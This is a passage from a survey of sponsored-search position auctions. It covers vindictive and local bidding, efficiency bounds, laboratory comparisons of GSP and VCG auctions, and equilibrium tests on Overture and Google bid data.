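These results assume that each bidder knows all the other bids and that values do not change. In *Convergence of Position Auctions under Myopic Best-Response Dynamics*, Cary, Das and colleagues (2014) extend the convergence result to a model in which click rates depend on how consumers search the page, and find that the entry of low-quality advertisers does not slow convergence. However, bids may never settle. In *Cyclical Bid Adjustments in Search-Engine Advertising*, Zhang and Feng (2011) model advertisers who adjust their bids over time, and the bid records they examine suggest that some adjustments are cyclical.

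### Vindictive bidding

Competitor busting is one form of vindictive bidding, in which an advertiser raises a rival's price at no immediate cost to itself. An advertiser might do this to exhaust a rival's budget and then face weaker competition. *Vindictive Bidding in Keyword Auctions* (Zhou and Lukose, 2006) simulates two such bidders whose bids can exceed their values.

Two bidders value a click at $1.00 and $0.50 and start by bidding those amounts. A third bidder bids $0.10, and the two slots draw 100 and 50 clicks. The lower-value bidder raises its bid to $0.99, which cuts the higher-value bidder's profit from $50 to $1. The higher-value bidder can earn $45 in slot 2, so it drops its bid to $0.98. The lower-value bidder is now in slot 1, paying $0.98 for a click worth $0.50, so it lowers its bid too. The two keep undercutting each other until the higher-value bidder bids $0.56 and the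 lower-value bidder bids $0.55. The higher-value bidder then earns $45 in slot 1 and has no reason to move down.

After the bidding war, the lower bidder earns the same $20 profit as before, and its rival earns $5 less. The lower bidder's final bid of $0.55 is above its value and at the top of the envy-free range. The version of competitor busting that Cary and colleagues use would have limited its bid to $0.50. Its rival would then have stayed in slot 1, and there would have been no war.

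Zhou and Lukose prove that a Nash equilibrium always exists when there is one vindictive pair. In equilibrium, two neighbours who are vindictive towards each other must be in order of value, with bids a cent apart. With three mutually vindictive bidders, there may be no equilibrium. Suppose all three value a click at $0.30, the fourth bid is $0.10, and the slots draw 100, 80 and 50 clicks. The three bids must be a cent apart. The bidder in slot 2 has no reason to move to slot 1 only if the lowest of the three bids is at least $0.20, but it prefers slot 3 if that bid is above $0.175. Both moves are to a neighbouring slot, so these bidders have no locally stable bids either.

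Zhou and Lukose also looked at the top seven Overture bids on 55 keywords related to "inkjet". About 40% of neighbouring bids were equal or a cent apart, which they take as a sign of vindictive bidding. But altruistic bidding leaves the same one-cent gap, and a single snapshot cannot show which advertiser moved last. Cary and colleagues cite this work for the claim that as many as 40% of bidders on Yahoo may be vindictive, but the figure refers to pairs of neighbouring bids, including ties, on only those 55 related keywords.

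The auction can remain stable with vindictive bidders if they limit their spite. Liang and Qi (2007), in *Cooperative or Vindictive*, distinguish a "malicious" bidder, who always bids a cent below the advertiser above, from a "conservative" one, who never gives up its own profit for revenge. A single malicious bidder can upset an equilibrium, but when vindictive bidders are conservative, there is always at least one equilibrium that ranks advertisers by value. Liang and Qi also consider a "selective" bidder, who is vindictive only if the advertiser above has a higher value. If the other bidders are cooperative and anticipate their rivals' responses, selective bidding leads to a unique equilibrium, which also ranks advertisers by value.

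### Bidders who see only neighbouring prices

In both balanced-bidding cycles, advertisers jump between slots 1 and 3. Markakis and Telelis study local bidders, who cannot do this because they move one slot at a time. These bidders revise a bid only if they want a different slot, and they use altruistic bidding or a version of competitor busting.

Both rules need a smallest bid increment, such as one cent, and a large increment could remove the equilibria of the original auction. Write γ for the largest ratio of a slot's click rate to that of the slot above. Markakis and Telelis prove that an envy-free equilibrium ranking advertisers by value survives if:

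- increment ≤ (1/γ − 1) × Δ.

Here Δ is the smallest difference between any two values, or the lowest value if that is smaller. In the example with A, B and C, Δ is $2. If the slots get 200 and 100 clicks, γ is one half and the increment can be as large as $2. If they get 200 and 199, the limit is just over one cent, and five-cent increments would skip B's whole envy-free range of $2.01 to $2.04.

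Markakis and Telelis found cases in which altruistic bidding never settles even when the increment meets this condition. They could not prove whether their version of competitor busting always settles, or whether either rule does when bidders move only one slot at a time. In their simulations, all three unresolved cases seemed to lead to an equilibrium with bidders ranked by value.

### How much value local bidders can lose

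Even if local bidders settle, they may end up in the wrong order. Markakis and Telelis measure the loss by total value, which is the sum over all slots of the holder's value per click times the slot's clicks. They leave out payments because these only move money from advertisers to the search engine. The local stability ratio is the highest possible total value divided by the total value at the worst locally stable bids.

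In the earlier example of a $20 advertiser stuck in slot 3, the slots draw 100, 20 and 19 clicks, and their holders value a click at $10, $3 and $20. The total value is $1,440, and ranking the advertisers by value would raise it to $2,257, which is 1.57 times as much.

For conservative bidders, Markakis and Telelis prove that the ratio is at most 1/(1 − γ) if γ is below 1. The proof starts with the advertiser who has the highest value, v. If it is in slot s and does not want to move up one slot, then:

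- (v − bₛ₊₁)xₛ ≥ (v − bₛ₋₁)xₛ₋₁.

It follows that bₛ₋₁ is at least (1 − γ)v. Every advertiser in a higher slot bids at least that much and, being conservative, values a click at no less than (1 − γ)v. The slots down to s therefore produce at least a fraction 1 − γ of the value they could produce. The proof then removes these slots and their holders and repeats the argument for the highest remaining value. The argument still holds when some bidders win no slot, because under local stability only the advertisers with the highest values win slots.

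Local bidders lose at most a share γ of the best total value. Markakis and Telelis use estimates by Feng, Bhargava and Pennock, who found that click rates fell by a factor of about 1.428 from one slot to the next. This makes γ about 0.70 and the bound, 1/(1 − γ), about 3.3, so local bidders keep at least 30% of the best total. Bid increments raise the bound to 1/(1 − γ) + 1/γ, or about 4.8, if bidders reach their bids by the local versions of altruistic bidding or competitor busting.

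The guarantee disappears if neighbouring slots can have equal click rates. For any fixed number α above 1, Markakis and Telelis construct auctions with k slots in which the ratio grows at least in proportion to α^(k/2). For example, with α = 2 and 20 slots, the top ten slots draw 512, 256, 128 clicks and so on down to one, and the bottom ten draw one click each. There are 20 advertisers, each valuing a click half as much as the one before. The ten with the highest values hold the bottom ten slots and bid almost nothing. None has a reason to move, because the nearest slot each can move up to also draws one click. Assigning the slots in order of value would produce about 256 times as much total value.

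The worst-case losses between these extremes are less clear. If clicks are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the upper bound equals the number of slots. Markakis and Telelis say their computed examples make it "evident" that this bound is tight, but the ratios they plot stay below 5.5 for up to 20 slots. Their slides list finding a lower bound that grows with the number of slots as an open problem. They also have no example that matches the 3.3 bound.

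### What a wider view is worth

The worst-case loss is much smaller when bidders consider every slot. In *Bounding the inefficiency of outcomes in generalized second price auctions*, Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2012) bound the price of anarchy, which is the same ratio with Nash equilibria in place of locally stable bids. For conservative bidders, it is at most 1.282 for any number of slots and any click rates, compared with an earlier bound of about 1.618. Their worst example has a ratio of 1.259.

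With two bidders and two slots, the worst ratio of optimal to actual total value is exactly 1.25. Suppose the slots get 200 and 100 clicks, and an advertiser who values a click at $5 bids $5 and holds slot 1. Its rival, who values a click at $10, bids nothing and gets slot 2 for free. The rival earns $1,000 in slot 2 and would earn the same in slot 1 at $5 a click, so it has no reason to move. The total value is $2,000, but it would be $2,500 if the two swapped slots. The worst ratio is the same for local bidders, because with only two slots every move is to an adjacent slot.

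A simpler proof by Caragiannis and colleagues, which gives a bound of 2, shows why distant moves matter on a longer page. Suppose a bidder with value v is in slot s, and a bidder with a lower value w holds a higher slot t. The first bidder would pay at most w per click to take slot t. If it does not want to move even so, then:

- vxₛ + wxₜ ≥ vxₜ.

Either the two slots draw similar numbers of clicks or the two bidders have similar values, so placing the bidders in the wrong order cannot waste much. Local stability guarantees this only for neighbouring slots. In the 20-slot example, every neighbouring pair satisfies the inequality, but the highest-value advertiser, who is in slot 11, is far from satisfying it with respect to slot 1.

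Caragiannis and colleagues also bound the losses of bidders who never reach an equilibrium but learn to keep their regret low. Regret is how much more a bidder would have earned over a period by using the best fixed bid throughout. The table gives worst-case guarantees for conservative bidders. For learning bidders, the guarantees apply to the average over a long run of auctions in which regret per auction shrinks towards zero.

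| Bidders | Largest possible ratio | Share of the best total value guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium, values known | 1.282 | 78% |
| Low regret, fixed values and quality scores | 2.310 | 43% |
| Low regret, varying values and quality scores | 2.927 | 34% |
| Locally stable, clicks falling by a factor of 1.428 | about 3.3 | 30% |
| Locally stable, equal click rates allowed | no limit | none |

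Assuming local rather than full rationality lowers the guarantee from 78% to 30% at the estimated click rates. The true loss may be smaller, since nobody has shown that local bidders can do that badly at those rates. But the difference can be very large on a page with many equal click rates, as the 20-slot example proves. If each slot draws less than about a fifth of the clicks of the slot above, the local bound is below 1.282 and also applies to Nash equilibria.

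### Learning without seeing rivals' bids

Low-regret bidders need less information than local bidders. They only have to observe whether they received a click and what it cost, and many known algorithms can keep regret low with that information. They do better in the worst case because they compare their results with those of every fixed bid, including bids that would move them several slots.

Caragiannis and colleagues show that even one such comparison limits how much value is lost. If no bidder would have earned more by always bidding half its value, total value is at least a quarter of the best possible. A bid of half its value would either have won the bidder its slot in the best ranking, or a higher one, at a price of no more than that bid, or have lost to someone who bid at least as much. A conservative bidder who bids that much also values a click at least that much. Adding up these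 possibilities over all bidders gives the bound. The $20 advertiser in slot 3 would fail this test, because a bid of $10 would have won it the far more profitable slot 1.

*Equilibria in Auctions with Ad Types* (2021) simulates advertisers that use low-regret learning algorithms, based on normalized bids from a large online advertising business. Revenue and welfare mostly showed a steeper hierarchy than in the simple case of two bidders, two slots and uniformly distributed values.

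Several recent papers study learning in first-price auctions instead. *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* (2026) notes that earlier theory had not shown that simple low-regret learning leads bidders to the second-price outcome, in which the winner pays the second-highest value. *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions* (2026) proves convergence under a stricter condition, that no bidder would have gained by replacing every use of one bid with another. These results do not carry over directly to the GSP, where a bidder's own bid does not set its price.

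Learning bidders may also collude to keep prices low. According to *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026), Banchio and Skrzypacz disrupted such collusion in ad auctions by switching from first-price to second-price rules. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), algorithms choose both product prices and bids for sponsored ads, and their collusion can help or harm consumers, depending on how consumers' search costs vary.

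## Laboratory experiments with human bidders

In a laboratory auction, the experimenter assigns each bidder a value per click and pays the bidder's profit in cash. Researchers can then calculate what a bidder would have earned in another slot, which they cannot do from a search engine's records.

*Theoretical and experimental investigations of the performance of keyword auction mechanisms* (Fukuda, Kamijo and colleagues, 2010) reports the first experiment that compared the GSP with VCG. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (Nisan and Noti, 2016) analyses a much faster experiment that the two ran with a colleague, Yaniv. In *Online Ad Auctions: An Experiment* (McLaughlin and Friedman, 2016), a study funded by Google, people could change their bids at any moment.

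| | Fukuda and colleagues | Nisan and Noti | McLaughlin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 90, in groups of five | 120, in groups of five | 22 sessions of eight, in groups of four |
| Length | 100 rounds | 1,500 auctions in 25 minutes | 20 periods of three minutes |
| Slots | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Click rates | 100, 80, 50, 40, 20 | 38%, 29%, 20%, 11%, 2% | 400, 280, 196 or 400, 380, 190 or 400, 160, 120 |
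| Values per click | 180, 160, 120, 100, 90 | 45, 39, 33, 27, 21 | For example 40, 30, 20, 10 or 47, 45, 40, 37 |
| Rivals' values | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Rivals' bids | Shown after each round | Hidden | Shown continuously |

Players in the second experiment could follow their own results but not other players' bids, according to Nisan and Noti's *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017). Half of them were also not told their own value and had to work it out from their earnings.

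*An Experimental Study of Sponsored-Search Auctions* (Che, Choi and Kim, 2012) tested only the GSP, with a minimal number of slots and bidders. It is the only one of the four experiments in which some subjects knew their rivals' values.

### Profitable moves that bidders missed

Bidders in the GSP learned to bid below their values. If all five bidders in Fukuda and colleagues' experiment had bid their values, the top bidder would have earned 2,000 points a round in slot 1, but could have earned 4,800 by lowering its bid to take slot 2. The table gives the median bids over the last 50 rounds, next to the lowest and highest bids possible in any envy-free equilibrium of the GSP.

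| Value per click | Median GSP bid | Envy-free GSP bids | Median VCG bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 101 | Anything above the second bid | 159 |
| 160 | 100 | 96 to 116 | 150.5 |
| 120 | 75 | 80 to 100 | 124 |
| 100 | 55 | 56 to 64 | 105 |
| 90 | 55 | 45 to 50 | 100 |

Fukuda and colleagues conclude that bids tended to settle within the envy-free bounds. The GSP medians are close to those bounds, but three fall outside them.

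Small misses like these are enough to make the bids locally unstable. Suppose one group had bid exactly the GSP medians, with the 100-point bidder in slot 4. The bidders in slots 1 and 4 would each gain by moving down one slot. The top bidder would earn 80 points on each of 100 clicks, or 8,000 a round. In slot 2 it would pay only 75 a click and earn 8,400, because the third bid is a little too low. The bidder in slot 4 would earn only 1,800, because the lowest bid is a little too high, but it would earn 2,000 in slot 5, which is free.

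Actual groups also missed profitable moves. In the first 50 rounds of the GSP, an average of 2.3 of the five bidders were making the best reply to the others' current bids. In the last 50 rounds, the average was 2.8. A bidder with a profitable one-slot move is not making its best reply, so on average at most 2.7 of the five bidders had such a move in the early rounds and at most 2.2 in the later ones. The true figures could be lower, since some of these bidders may have had only longer profitable moves. Under VCG, the average number of bidders making best replies rose more, from 2.4 to 3.3.

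The five bidders' bids rarely formed an equilibrium. Of the 900 rounds played under each auction, 12 GSP rounds were Nash equilibria, none of them envy-free. Under VCG, 66 rounds were Nash equilibria and 11 were envy-free. Part of this difference arises because more combinations of bids are equilibria under VCG. Fukuda and colleagues calculated that if everyone bid random whole numbers up to 350, Nash equilibria would be about 30 times as common under VCG as under the GSP, and envy-free ones about 90 times as common. VCG also has an obvious equilibrium, in which everyone bids their true value, and bidders can reach it without coordinating.

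Subjects responded to the previous round's bids. In the GSP, 57% of bids were a best reply to them, and 87% would have earned at least as much against them as the bidder's previous bid. The 87% includes every bid that the subject left unchanged, so it is weaker evidence than it seems.

Best replies can also be harder to find in the GSP. In an example from Fukuda and colleagues, a bidder with a value of 100 faces rival bids of 100, 78, 60 and 55. Its payoffs in slots 1 to 5 are 0, 1,760, 2,000, 1,800 and 2,000, so slots 3 and 5 are equally good and slot 4 is worse. If the rival bid of 60 were 59, slot 3 would be the best, but a bidder moving up from slot 5 one slot at a time would first lose 200 points in slot 4. The same kind of loss kept the $20 advertiser in slot 3 in the earlier example.

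In McLaughlin and Friedman's experiment, the losing bidder was a likely source of instability. In the envy-free equilibrium they use as a benchmark, this bidder bids its full value but earns nothing, so it has little reason to bid that much. More than three quarters of the losing bidder's GSP bids were below the benchmark. A low losing bid lowers the price of slot 3, which can tempt the bidder in slot 2 to move down. With values of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the first set of click rates, this happens when the loser bids less than about 5.7 instead of its full value of 10, if the others bid as predicted. With values of 47, 45, 40 and 37 and click rates of 400, 380 and 190, it happens when the loser bids anything less than 32 instead of 37.

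Bids never settled in Nisan and Noti's experiment. Subjects changed their bids more often as the session went on, even under VCG with known values, where one bid is always optimal. For each minute, the researchers compared each bidder's earnings with what the best fixed bid for that minute would have earned. The shortfall, or regret, still fell in every version of the auction, to about 15% of the best fixed bid's earnings by the end.

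### Who overbids, and whether practice cures it

Experimenters use "overbidding" to mean either bidding more than a click is worth to the bidder or bidding more than the bidder would in the envy-free equilibrium with VCG payments. When advertiser B bids $3.50 for clicks worth $4, for example, it overbids only in the second sense, and its bid is still envy-free.

Che and colleagues found overbidding in the second sense both in a one-shot game, where subjects knew each other's values, and in a repeated game closer to a real search auction. Bids were similar in the two games, so hidden values cannot fully explain the overbidding. The later journal version, *An experimental study of sponsored-search auctions* (Che, Choi and Kim, 2017), reports that bids were consistent with the leading equilibrium notions but well above the VCG outcome. This is evidence against the lowest envy-free bids as a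 prediction, but much weaker evidence against envy-freeness itself.

In Fukuda and colleagues' GSP auctions, the lowest-value bidders typically bid 55 for clicks worth 90 to them, which is still more than any envy-free equilibrium allows. Under VCG, where truthful bidding is optimal, the three lowest-value bidders typically bid 4 to 10 points above their values, while the two highest-value bidders bid below theirs.

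Overbidding under VCG often costs a bidder nothing and makes higher bidders pay more. Fukuda and colleagues suspect that some subjects overbid out of spite. In most groups, the two lowest bids rose and fell together, as they would if one bidder kept its bid just below the other's. Subjects in both auctions were asked afterwards whether they had raised their bids to make higher bidders pay more, and they most often chose "agree".

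Nisan and Noti found that the cost of poor bidding depended heavily on a bidder's value. Over the second half of the session, the bidders with the highest value lost less than 6% of what their best fixed bid would have earned, while those with the lowest value lost more than 50%. The experimenters had assigned the values at random, so differences between the participants cannot explain the gap. Nisan and Noti think that low-value bidders grew frustrated at repeatedly losing and kept trying to win a better slot.

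The amounts were small, because low-value bidders have little to lose. A bidder with a value of 21 coins earns 0.42 coins per auction from slot 5, which is free and gets a click 2% of the time. If it moves up to slot 4 and pays 20 coins a click, it earns 0.11 coins. It loses almost three quarters of its profit, but this is only about 0.3 coins per auction, while the top bidder can earn about 6.

Practice reduced overbidding much more in McLaughlin and Friedman's experiment. Overbidding in the GSP was "rampant" in the first four periods, particularly among the two bidders with the highest values. Bids then fell, and the researchers analysed only the fifth period onward. In that data, the median bids of the second and third bidders were at or slightly above the benchmark in both auctions. Some overbidding remained under VCG, but most of the losing bidder's overbids were small.

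What subjects saw probably explains part of the difference. McLaughlin and Friedman's screen showed the bidder's current rate of profit and turned red when it was negative, but did not announce who had won which slot. The researchers suggest that this dampened the "joy of winning", and that bidders also learned faster because they could try many bids in a short time.

### Efficiency and revenue

In the table, efficiency measures how well the auctions ranked bidders by value. It is 100% if the bidders are in order of value and 0% if the ranking is no better than a random order. (Fukuda and colleagues set 0% at the reverse order, which gives 88% and 91% instead of the figures here.) Revenue is a percentage of what VCG would collect from truthful bidders.

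| Experiment | GSP efficiency | VCG efficiency | GSP revenue | VCG revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fukuda and colleagues, last 50 rounds | 76% | 82% | 99% | 106% |
| McLaughlin and Friedman, values far apart | 86% | 89% | 109% | 95% |
| McLaughlin and Friedman, values close together | 56% | 77% | 89% | 92% |
| The same, with identical instructions for both auctions | 66% | 81% | 90% | 92% |

None of the revenue differences between the two auctions is statistically significant at the 5% level. Fukuda and colleagues found no significant difference in efficiency either, but McLaughlin and Friedman found that VCG was more efficient, by a wide margin when values were close together.

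They attribute this to bid shading, which pushes GSP bids close together. When the values are 47, 45, 40 and 37 and the click rates are 400, 380 and 190, the second and third bidders should bid about 38.8 and 38.5 in the benchmark equilibrium, compared with 45 and 40 under VCG. In the GSP, a bid that is half a point too low puts the 45-point bidder in slot 3, where it earns 1,520 but could earn 2,470 by moving back up to slot 2. With values of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and weaker competition for the top slots, the second and third GSP bids should be about five points apart, so the same mistake would do no harm.

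The efficiency scale makes such mistakes look larger than they are. Swapping the 45-point and 40-point bidders lowers efficiency from 100% to 62% but wastes only 2% of the total value of the clicks. When values are this similar, even a random order produces 94% of the highest possible total value. Fukuda and colleagues' GSP auctions wasted about 3% of that value.

The evidence for VCG's advantage also comes from few independent groups. In the first phase, McLaughlin and Friedman ran two sessions of each auction with widely spaced values and three with close ones. But the advantage reappeared when they gave VCG and GSP subjects the same simplified instructions, so a clearer explanation of VCG cannot be the cause. In another test, they switched the auction rules halfway through. Efficiency fell by about 10 percentage points when subjects went from VCG to the GSP and did not change significantly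 when they went from the GSP to VCG.

McLaughlin and Friedman think that low bids from the losing bidder offset the extra revenue VCG might collect by ranking bidders better. Suppose four bidders have values of 40, 30, 20 and 10, and three slots have click rates of 400, 280 and 196. A VCG auction with truthful bids collects 12,840. If the loser bids zero instead of 10, the three winners each pay 1,960 less and revenue falls by 46%. Under the GSP, only the winner of slot 3 would pay 1,960 less.

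In Nisan and Noti's experiment, both auctions also came close to the best ranking and raised roughly the predicted revenue or more, although bids never settled. By the end, they achieved 90% to 95% of the best possible value. An auction can thus give the search engine a good ranking and the expected revenue even when individual bidders could still gain by changing their bids.

### Recovering values from bids

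Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos proposed a method for inferring advertisers' values from Microsoft's bid data, assuming only that bidders keep their regret low. Nisan and Noti could test this method because they knew their bidders' true values.

The researchers estimated each bidder's value from the bids in the second half of each session. They tried every whole number from 1 to 60 as the value and chose the one that gave the bidder the lowest regret.

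They compared the low-regret method with two established methods for the GSP. One assumes that the bids in every auction are the lowest envy-free ones. The other assumes that a bidder's average bid is the best reply to the whole range of rival bids that bidder faced. The typical error, measured in a way that weights large errors heavily, was 25.5% for low regret, 28.9% for the best reply and 30.6% for envy-free bids. Only the difference between low regret and envy-free bids was statistically significant. Under VCG, the low-regret method did exactly as well as averaging a bidder's bids, with an error of 23.4%.

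These errors are large. Guessing the average value of 33 for everyone would have given a typical error of 30.7%. On a plain average, which gives large misses less weight, the three methods do better than this guess, with errors of 18% to 21% against 24%, and they do so without using the average value.

All three methods were least accurate for low-value bidders, who bid as if their clicks were worth more. The regret method overestimated the lowest value by 37% on average in the GSP. Nisan and Noti made it more accurate by averaging over all possible values, with more weight on those that implied less regret. Correcting each estimate for the bidder's usual slot also helped, but they calculated that correction from the true values, which are not available in a real auction.

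Only 13.3% of the GSP auctions in the second half had bids that satisfied the envy-free method's inequalities for any set of values. The bids needed an average adjustment of just 3.65% to satisfy them, but adjusting them made the method's estimates slightly worse.

### Small stakes and known click rates

Subjects in Fukuda and colleagues' experiment earned about $25 each, more than half of it a fixed fee for taking part. Each yen was worth 400 points. At the median GSP bids, the top bidder therefore stood to gain one yen a round, or about a cent, from moving down one slot, and the gain to the bidder in slot 4 was half that. People who ignore gains this small may behave differently when a slot costs thousands of dollars.

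The sessions may also have been too short for bidders to finish learning. Best replies were still becoming more common in the later rounds of Fukuda and colleagues' experiment, and McLaughlin and Friedman regrouped their subjects and gave them new values every three minutes. Slow learning is a less convincing explanation for the low-value bidders in Nisan and Noti's experiment, whose regret had levelled off well before the end.

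Subjects in all three comparisons of the GSP with VCG knew exactly how many clicks each slot would bring. An advertiser has to estimate this, and a small error can make it miss a profitable move. At Fukuda and colleagues' median bids, the top bidder would profit by moving down to slot 2, which draws 80 clicks, but it would stay where it was if it believed the number was 76. In Nisan and Noti's GSP auctions, subjects who had to work out their own value also had significantly more regret than those who were told it.

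The experiments also left out budgets, reserve prices and quality scores. McLaughlin and Friedman see no reason why these would reverse their findings, but say only new experiments can settle it. Some later work is closer to real auctions. *Experimental Evaluation of Sponsored Search Auction Mechanisms* (Shang and Vragov, 2015) compared ranking ads by relevance, by click rate and by both, and found that the choice significantly affected revenue and advertisers' profits. *Theoretical and Experimental Analysis of Multikeyword Sponsored Search Auctions with Grouping* (Nakagawa and Funaki) studied auctions in which one bid covers several search terms. With two bidders and all the terms grouped under one keyword, a bidder's best bid is the weighted average of its values for the separate terms, whatever its rival bids.

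## Tests of recorded bids against the equilibrium inequalities

Researchers who study real auctions do not know what a click is worth to each advertiser, so they can only check whether some set of values per click would make the recorded bids an equilibrium. The main tests appeared between 2005 and 2008 and used bids from the auctions' first years.

### Overture's first-price records

Overture's first-price auction is a useful comparison because theory predicts that its bids will not settle. Ostrovsky and Edelman obtained the bids on Overture's top 1,000 keywords from June 15, 2002, to June 14, 2003. Edelman (2006), in *Bidding for Sponsored Link Advertisements at Internet Search Engines*, counts 18,634,347 bids from 10,475 bidders and lists the bids in one cycle. At 6:30 a.m. on June 17, 2002, four advertisers were bidding between $5.91 and $5.96 on the same keyword. By 11:45 that night,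 they had bid each other up to $10.02. One of them then cut its bid to $5.12, and another followed at $5.13.

Ostrovsky and Edelman also estimated what these cycles cost Overture. They assumed that nobody bids above value and treated each advertiser's highest bid in a week as its value. The true value may be higher, so their revenue estimates are lower bounds. On keywords with an average of at least ten bidders, truthful bidding under VCG would have earned about 7% more than the actual auction. Across all 1,000 keywords, the estimate for VCG was 34% below actual revenue. The lowest envy-free GSP bids earn the same revenue as truthful VCG, so the estimates also apply to a GSP auction that had settled at those bids.

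By 2005, Google and Yahoo both used second-price rules. Ostrovsky and Edelman checked the rankings for ten keywords about every seven minutes from March 23 to April 4 of that year. The top ad kept its place for a median of only 14 minutes on each search engine. That figure exaggerates the turnover on a typical keyword, because keywords whose top ad changes often contribute more stays to the median. The median stay for an individual keyword was 21 minutes or less for seven of the ten on Google but for only three on Yahoo, where Travelocity held the top place for "car rent" throughout.

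The researchers had no bids for this period. They think advertisers were reacting to each other, since the value of a click is unlikely to change every few minutes, but they could not rule out technical causes. On Google, a change in quality scores could also have reordered the ads. In Zhang and Feng's model, cycles in which bids climb and then collapse can arise under second-price rules as well as first-price ones.

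### One day of Google auctions

Varian tested bids from Google's ad auctions in the same paper that set out the symmetric Nash equilibrium. He took a random sample of 2,425 auctions from one day, each with at least five ads. The paper, last revised in November 2006, does not give the date of the auctions.

Varian tested whether the incremental cost per click never falls from one slot to the next one up. To allow for quality scores, he used weighted prices, in which the price of a slot is the next advertiser's bid times that advertiser's score. He writes that the data "often" meet this condition, but he does not say how often. For the other auctions, he calculated the smallest adjustment to the quality scores that would make the data meet it. He chose to adjust the scores because advertisers find them the hardest part of the auction to observe.

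Write Pₛ for the weighted price of slot s times its clicks, and dₛ for the factor that adjusts it. The test finds the factors that minimize the sum of (dₛ − 1)² while satisfying, for each slot with neighbours on both sides:

- (dₛ₋₁Pₛ₋₁ − dₛPₛ)/(xₛ₋₁ − xₛ) ≥ (dₛPₛ − dₛ₊₁Pₛ₊₁)/(xₛ − xₛ₊₁).

For example, suppose three slots draw 900, 600 and 400 clicks at weighted prices of $1.05, $1.00 and $0.80. An extra click costs $1.40 when moving from slot 3 to slot 2 but only $1.15 when moving from slot 2 to slot 1, so the bids violate the equilibrium inequalities. The smallest correction raises the first price by 2.1%, lowers the second by 3.3% and raises the third by 1.1%. Both incremental costs are then about $1.28, and the average size of the adjustments is 2.2%.

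Across the 2,425 auctions, the average adjustment had a mean of 5.8% and a median of 4.8%, and very few auctions needed more than 10%. Varian concludes that relatively small changes make the data consistent with the theory. He adds that Nash equilibrium would require even smaller changes, and the same is true of local stability.

He also shows the value ranges for one keyword before and after adjustment:

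| Slot | Price per click | Value per click, raw data | Value per click, adjusted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.48 | at least $1.19 | at least $1.19 |
| 2 | $0.60 | $1.29 to $2.26 | $1.15 to $2.26 |
| 3 | $0.48 | $0.60 to $1.66 | $1.19 to $1.48 |
| 4 | $0.23 | none (at least $0.72, at most $0.30) | $0.60 to $0.61 |
| 5 | $0.40 | $1.68 to $1.79 | $1.47 to $1.49 |
| 6 | $0.07 | $0.23 to $0.84 | $0.34 to $0.74 |
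| 7 | $0.24 | none (at least $1.32, at most $0.83) | $1.08 to $1.19 |
| 8 | $0.21 | $0.05 to $1.63 | $0.05 to $1.33 |

In the raw data, no value per click fits the advertisers in slots 4 and 7. The adjustment gives them a range, but it also changes their neighbours' ranges. For example, the lowest possible value for the advertiser in slot 3 rises from $0.60 to $1.19. The range for slot 4 is a penny wide only because the adjustment stops as soon as the inequality holds. Varian reads the table as showing that a click is worth about a dollar and costs about 50 cents, although the eight prices average 34 cents.

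### Could the test have failed?

An average adjustment of 5.8% is hard to interpret without knowing how large an adjustment bids chosen some other way would need. Varian reports no such benchmark, though running the same calculation on random bids would have provided one.

The ranking rule alone makes the test easier to pass, because a higher slot never has a lower weighted price. Suppose each slot draws two thirds as many clicks as the slot above. An advertiser then fails the envy-free test only if the gap between its weighted bid and the next one down is less than two thirds of the gap below that. Evenly spaced bids therefore pass, whatever the advertisers' values.

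If weighted bids were random, with every amount up to some maximum equally likely, an advertiser with neighbours on both sides would fail 40% of the time. A page of eight ads would then have two or three empty ranges, and the page in the table has two. Random bids would fail the weaker test of local stability only 16% of the time. One page is weak evidence about 2,425 auctions, and Google's click rates may have fallen at a different pace, but a page of bids can look like an equilibrium by chance.

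The small adjustments needed to satisfy the equilibrium inequalities also do not show that bids have settled. The bids in Nisan and Noti's experiment never settled, yet the average adjustment needed was even smaller.

Google's page layout may also have contributed to the rising incremental costs needed to pass the test. Google sometimes promoted ads from the first two slots on the right-hand side to the top of the page, and Varian suggests that advertisers bid extra in the hope of promotion. This would make the top slots more expensive for a reason outside the model.

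An exact test, however, would have been too strict. *Computational Analysis of Perfect-Information Position Auctions* (2014) simulated auctions in which bids had to be whole multiples of a small unit, as real bids are. Most of these auctions had no envy-free equilibrium, although most had hundreds or thousands of Nash equilibria. The Nash equilibrium with the least envy always had very little envy, so advertisers who bid in whole cents could be in equilibrium and still need a small adjustment to pass the test.

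### Five search terms over four months

Börgers and colleagues followed the same advertisers from February 3 to May 31, 2004, collecting bids about every 15 minutes from Overture's public bid tool for the terms "broadband", "flower", "loan", "outsourcing" and "refinance". They had drawn words at random from a dictionary and kept those with high bids, because advertisers may be more careful when more money is at stake. The average price of the top slot ranged from $2.05 a click for "broadband" to $6.92 for "refinance".

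The researchers counted a bid only when an advertiser placed or changed it, so they did not treat a bid as a mistake merely because the advertiser had been slow to update it. There were plenty of changes to study. On average, an advertiser placed or revised a bid on a term every 43 minutes. (The paper equates this with 63 changes a day, but 43 minutes implies about 33. The higher number is the figure for "flower", the busiest term.)

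The researchers assumed that each new bid was the advertiser's best reply to the others' current bids. Each bid then limits what clicks can be worth to that advertiser, and the researchers checked whether one set of values satisfied all the limits. They allowed the value of a click to differ between slots and assumed that each slot draws 1.5 times as many clicks as the slot below, the average ratio in weekly click data.

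One kind of contradiction is easy to see. If an advertiser pays $2.50 a click for slot 3 on Monday but goes without any slot on Tuesday, when slot 3 would have cost $2, no fixed value for slot 3 explains both choices. Another kind involves two slots:

| Day | Slot chosen | Price there | Price of the other slot | Implied value per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | $4.00 | $3.00 | at least $6.00 |
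| Tuesday | 2 | $1.50 | $2.50 | at most $4.50 |

The last column assumes that a click is worth the same in both slots, but the contradiction remains even if the values differ. The advertiser could have gained on one of the two days by moving one slot, unless its values changed overnight.

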